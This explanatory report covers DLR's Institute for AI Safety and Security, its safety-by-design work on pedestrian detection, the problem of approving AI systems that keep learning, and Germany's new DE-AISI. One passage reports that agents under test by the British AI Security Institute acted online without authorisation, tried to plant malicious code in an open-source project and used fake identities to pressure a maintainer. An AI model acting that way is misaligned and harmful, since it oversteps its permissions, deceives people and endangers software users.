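DLR gave no reason for changing the English name from "Artificial Intelligence Security" to "AI Safety and Security". The most likely explanation is translation, since the German name, which DLR still uses, covers both safety and security. Safety was part of the plan from the start, since in 2020 DLR wanted to make AI work "safely and reliably". By 2022 the new name also matched the division of work between Ulm and Sankt Augustin.

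DLR explained why it added data to the mission. In 2022 it counted the storage and exchange of sensitive data as part of research on safety-critical AI. On the 2026 page, it also gave a reason from transport. A delivery by ship, train and van involves several companies, and planning it well requires data from all of them.

The shift to ground transport shows only in the wording. DLR's page is undated, so the wording could have changed at any time after the opening. A possible reason is that the institute's projects Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility and Catena-X are largely about cars, and Köster had spent most of his time at DLR on road traffic. The same page still lists energy and aerospace among the applications, and DLR's *Safety-critical AI applications* gives them the same weight as transport.

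The 2026 page also still covers ethical, legal and social questions, but only in a few words, and it no longer uses the term "ethical". The strategy department still works on ethics, so only the wording may have changed.

The 2026 page also confirms the institute's link to the federal AI strategy of December 2020, which called for an expansion of infrastructure research. DLR describes this expansion as "intrinsic to the institute".

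### Safety and security by design

At the opening in 2022, Köster called "safety and security by design" a defining concept for developing algorithms. It means that engineers plan for faults and attacks from the start and throughout development. Leaving the search for weaknesses until the end is risky with AI that learns from data. If the training images leave out a group of people, for example, instead of correcting a line of code, the team has to collect new images, retrain the system and repeat the tests.

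Safe AI Engineering, the automated driving project the institute helps coordinate, applies the idea to software that recognises pedestrians. It has 24 partners and runs for three years, according to DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*. Its budget is €34.5 million, half of it public funding. The partners test their methods in three stages, from static scenes to complex, moving traffic.

Work on such a system starts with describing where the car will drive and whom it must recognise there. The training images are effectively part of this description. According to the trade site All About Industries, the system will fail if critical scenarios are missing from the data. If the images include no wheelchair users, for instance, the software has little chance to learn what they look like. Engineers also have to ask at this stage who could tamper with the images.

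Testing then has to show more than good average accuracy. All About Industries gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate. At 30 images a second, it still produces 108 wrong results an hour. Most may be harmless, because the software gets the next image right a fraction of a second later. But if most of the errors involve children at dusk, the detector is seriously dangerous despite its high average accuracy.

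The project draws on three international standards, which cover different causes of accidents:

- ISO 26262 is about faults in a car's electronics, such as a camera that stops working.
- SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is about accidents in which nothing is broken. Low sun might dazzle a perfectly good camera.
- ISO/PAS 8800 is about AI in road vehicles, including how developers should check and maintain their data.

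To get approval, the manufacturer has to use all this to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. DLR expects the project's results to help the authorities that examine such arguments. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes the same project and says the argument should cover the system's whole life, from planning to monitoring on the road.

The institute's researchers develop methods to monitor how uncertain the software is about what it has recognised, so that a car could slow down when it is unsure whether a shape is a person. This helps only if the uncertainty estimates are good, because a detector that is wrong but rates its answer as certain would not trigger a warning.

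Suppose a city allows electric scooters two years after the car's approval, and the software often misses their riders. The manufacturer adds images of scooters to the training data, retrains the system and sends the new version to its cars over the mobile network. Retraining can change the whole neural network, not just the part that deals with scooters, and the software may have become worse at recognising children at dusk. So the engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

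Attackers could also exploit the update by slipping misleading pictures into the new training data or sending the cars a forged version. The manufacturer can check where its data come from to guard against misleading pictures, and digitally sign each update so that cars reject any other software. It should also test the new version with deliberately manipulated images.

Safety and security can conflict. After a new attack becomes known, security engineers want to send out a fix within days, while safety engineers want to finish their tests first. That is a good reason to have the same people think about both, and DLR calls this combination the institute's "unique selling point".

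In practice, the institute seems to have worked out its method for safety before security. DLR's *Designing safe AI robotics for people, mobility and logistics* describes BAMKI, a project led by the institute that extends an existing safety-by-design method to security. The project uses service robots in logistics as test cases. The robots have to be safe for the people working next to them even if somebody tries to interfere with the AI.

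### Approving a system that keeps learning

An authority that approves a type of car normally relies on every copy being the same. Occasional updates already complicate approval, because some of the evidence for the old version no longer applies to the new one. A car that kept learning while it drove would be even harder to approve. If two cars left the factory with identical software, and one spent a month in Hamburg and the other a month in the Alps, they would end up behaving differently, and the authority would have tested neither version.

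The authority could restrict what the system may learn, but it would have to set those limits before knowing what the system will encounter. Tight limits would also remove much of the benefit of learning.

After an accident, investigators would need to know which version of the system was running, what it had learned and whether anybody had manipulated it. The research programme Forensics of Intelligent Systems, announced on idw, is a response to the continuing lack of reliable standards and tools for proving such manipulation.

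One possible answer is to keep updating the evidence after approval. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* proposes a safety argument that connects the original requirements and test results with data from cars in use. An authority could then judge both the product a manufacturer first submitted and how the manufacturer controls changes to it. But the authority would depend heavily on data from the company it is supposed to check.

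On its 2026 page, the DLR institute asks under what conditions authorities can approve AI systems "with online update capabilities", and leaves the question open. It also doesn't define the phrase, which could mean updates from the manufacturer, learning on the road or both.

DLR's *Safe and standard-compliant AI* examines how to make AI compatible with safety certification and what it would take to apply international standards in practice. The institute aims to provide a scientific basis for this, with systems whose decisions people can understand and explain. *Safe AI-Methods* adds test procedures that engineers can use throughout development and operation. *Cybersecurity and Resilience for AI* covers the effects of deliberate and accidental manipulation.

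These are useful parts of an approval procedure, but none of the pages describes a complete one. The most concrete work is in Safe AI Engineering, which planned to present its methods to industry, researchers and politicians at the 2026 trade fair IAA Transportation, according to the fair's *Expert Event*.

### DE-AISI, the other German institute for AI safety

The "Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut", usually called DE-AISI, started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026). It is the government's institute for assessing frontier models, the most advanced general AI models. Despite the similar name, it is separate from DLR's Institut für KI-Sicherheit and has a different job.

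A pedestrian detector has one task, and engineers can check its results against images in which people have marked every pedestrian. A frontier model can help with a tax return, repair a bank's software or find a way to break into that software, and nobody can list everything users will ask the model to do. Government testers therefore look for dangerous abilities and check how well the developer's safeguards work.

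The tests also carry risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the British AI Security Institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the internet. One tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the British institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it.

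The British institute is nevertheless the model for the German one, as Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said in DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). Britain founded its institute in 2023. It now has more than 250 employees and a yearly budget of over €76 million, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. Bitkom wanted at least €100 million for DE-AISI's first two years and €75 million a year after that, as well as salaries above the usual public pay scales to attract leading researchers.

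Germany promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to support AI safety institutes. Its National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June 2026 to set one up. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had handled the new institute's tasks, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The government started with staff and expertise from existing authorities. The BSI covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety more broadly and also helps enforce the European Union's AI Act. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes DE-AISI as a "think and do tank", not a regulator.

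That distinction may be hard to maintain. AI companies give testers confidential access to their models voluntarily, and might hesitate if an enforcement authority could use the findings against them. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend a clear separation from both authorities' regulatory work. They suggest a government-owned company as a possible legal form, which could also make it easier to pay competitive salaries.

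Bavaria campaigned to bring the institute to Munich and the Saarland to bring it to Saarbrücken, while individual members of the Bundestag supported Dresden and Darmstadt. Choosing Bonn would have put it in the same city as the BSI's headquarters. The Saarland's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered to consider paying the rent for a time, much as host states contribute to the cost of DLR institutes. The federal government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries. It has not decided on a location for the second phase, and the Saarland intends to try again.

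As of 27 October 2026, the government had no concrete long-term plans for DE-AISI's organisation, staff or funding, but intended to expand the institute step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

### DLR's place and the risk of duplication

No role for DLR in DE-AISI could be found. Pralle and colleagues discuss in some detail the authorities, research institutes and cities involved, and they cite the BSI as Bonn's advantage, but they do not mention DLR or its institute in nearby Sankt Augustin.

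The different missions probably explain much of this. DLR's researchers mostly work on AI for a known purpose, and their results are for manufacturers and the authorities that approve products. DE-AISI advises the federal government about models that companies have built for almost any purpose. Experts seem to see the two as different kinds of institution. Before the June decision, CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* described Germany as one of the few major AI nations without a safety institute, although DLR's had been open since 2022.

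CERTAIN, a European research centre for trusted AI, also reported that its board member Kevin Baum had warned against simply building "another centre" and further fragmenting the field. Baum wanted an institute that would connect existing authorities, researchers, companies and standards bodies. He had helped write a competing concept for such an institute with researchers from the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the cybersecurity centre CISPA, so his warning was also an argument for that plan.

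Wählisch also worries about overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion over who must act when somebody finds a serious threat. France dealt with this by joining four existing organisations in one national institute, without creating a new legal entity. Bitkom wanted to avoid duplication by limiting DE-AISI to frontier models and clearly separating its research from that of existing institutions.

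None of these critics names the DLR institute as part of the problem, and its overlap with DE-AISI is small as long as DE-AISI concentrates on frontier models. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers also want DE-AISI to deal with privacy, ethics and human oversight. If the government followed their advice, the overlap would grow, because the DLR institute already works on ethics, the protection of personal data and how people can work safely with AI.
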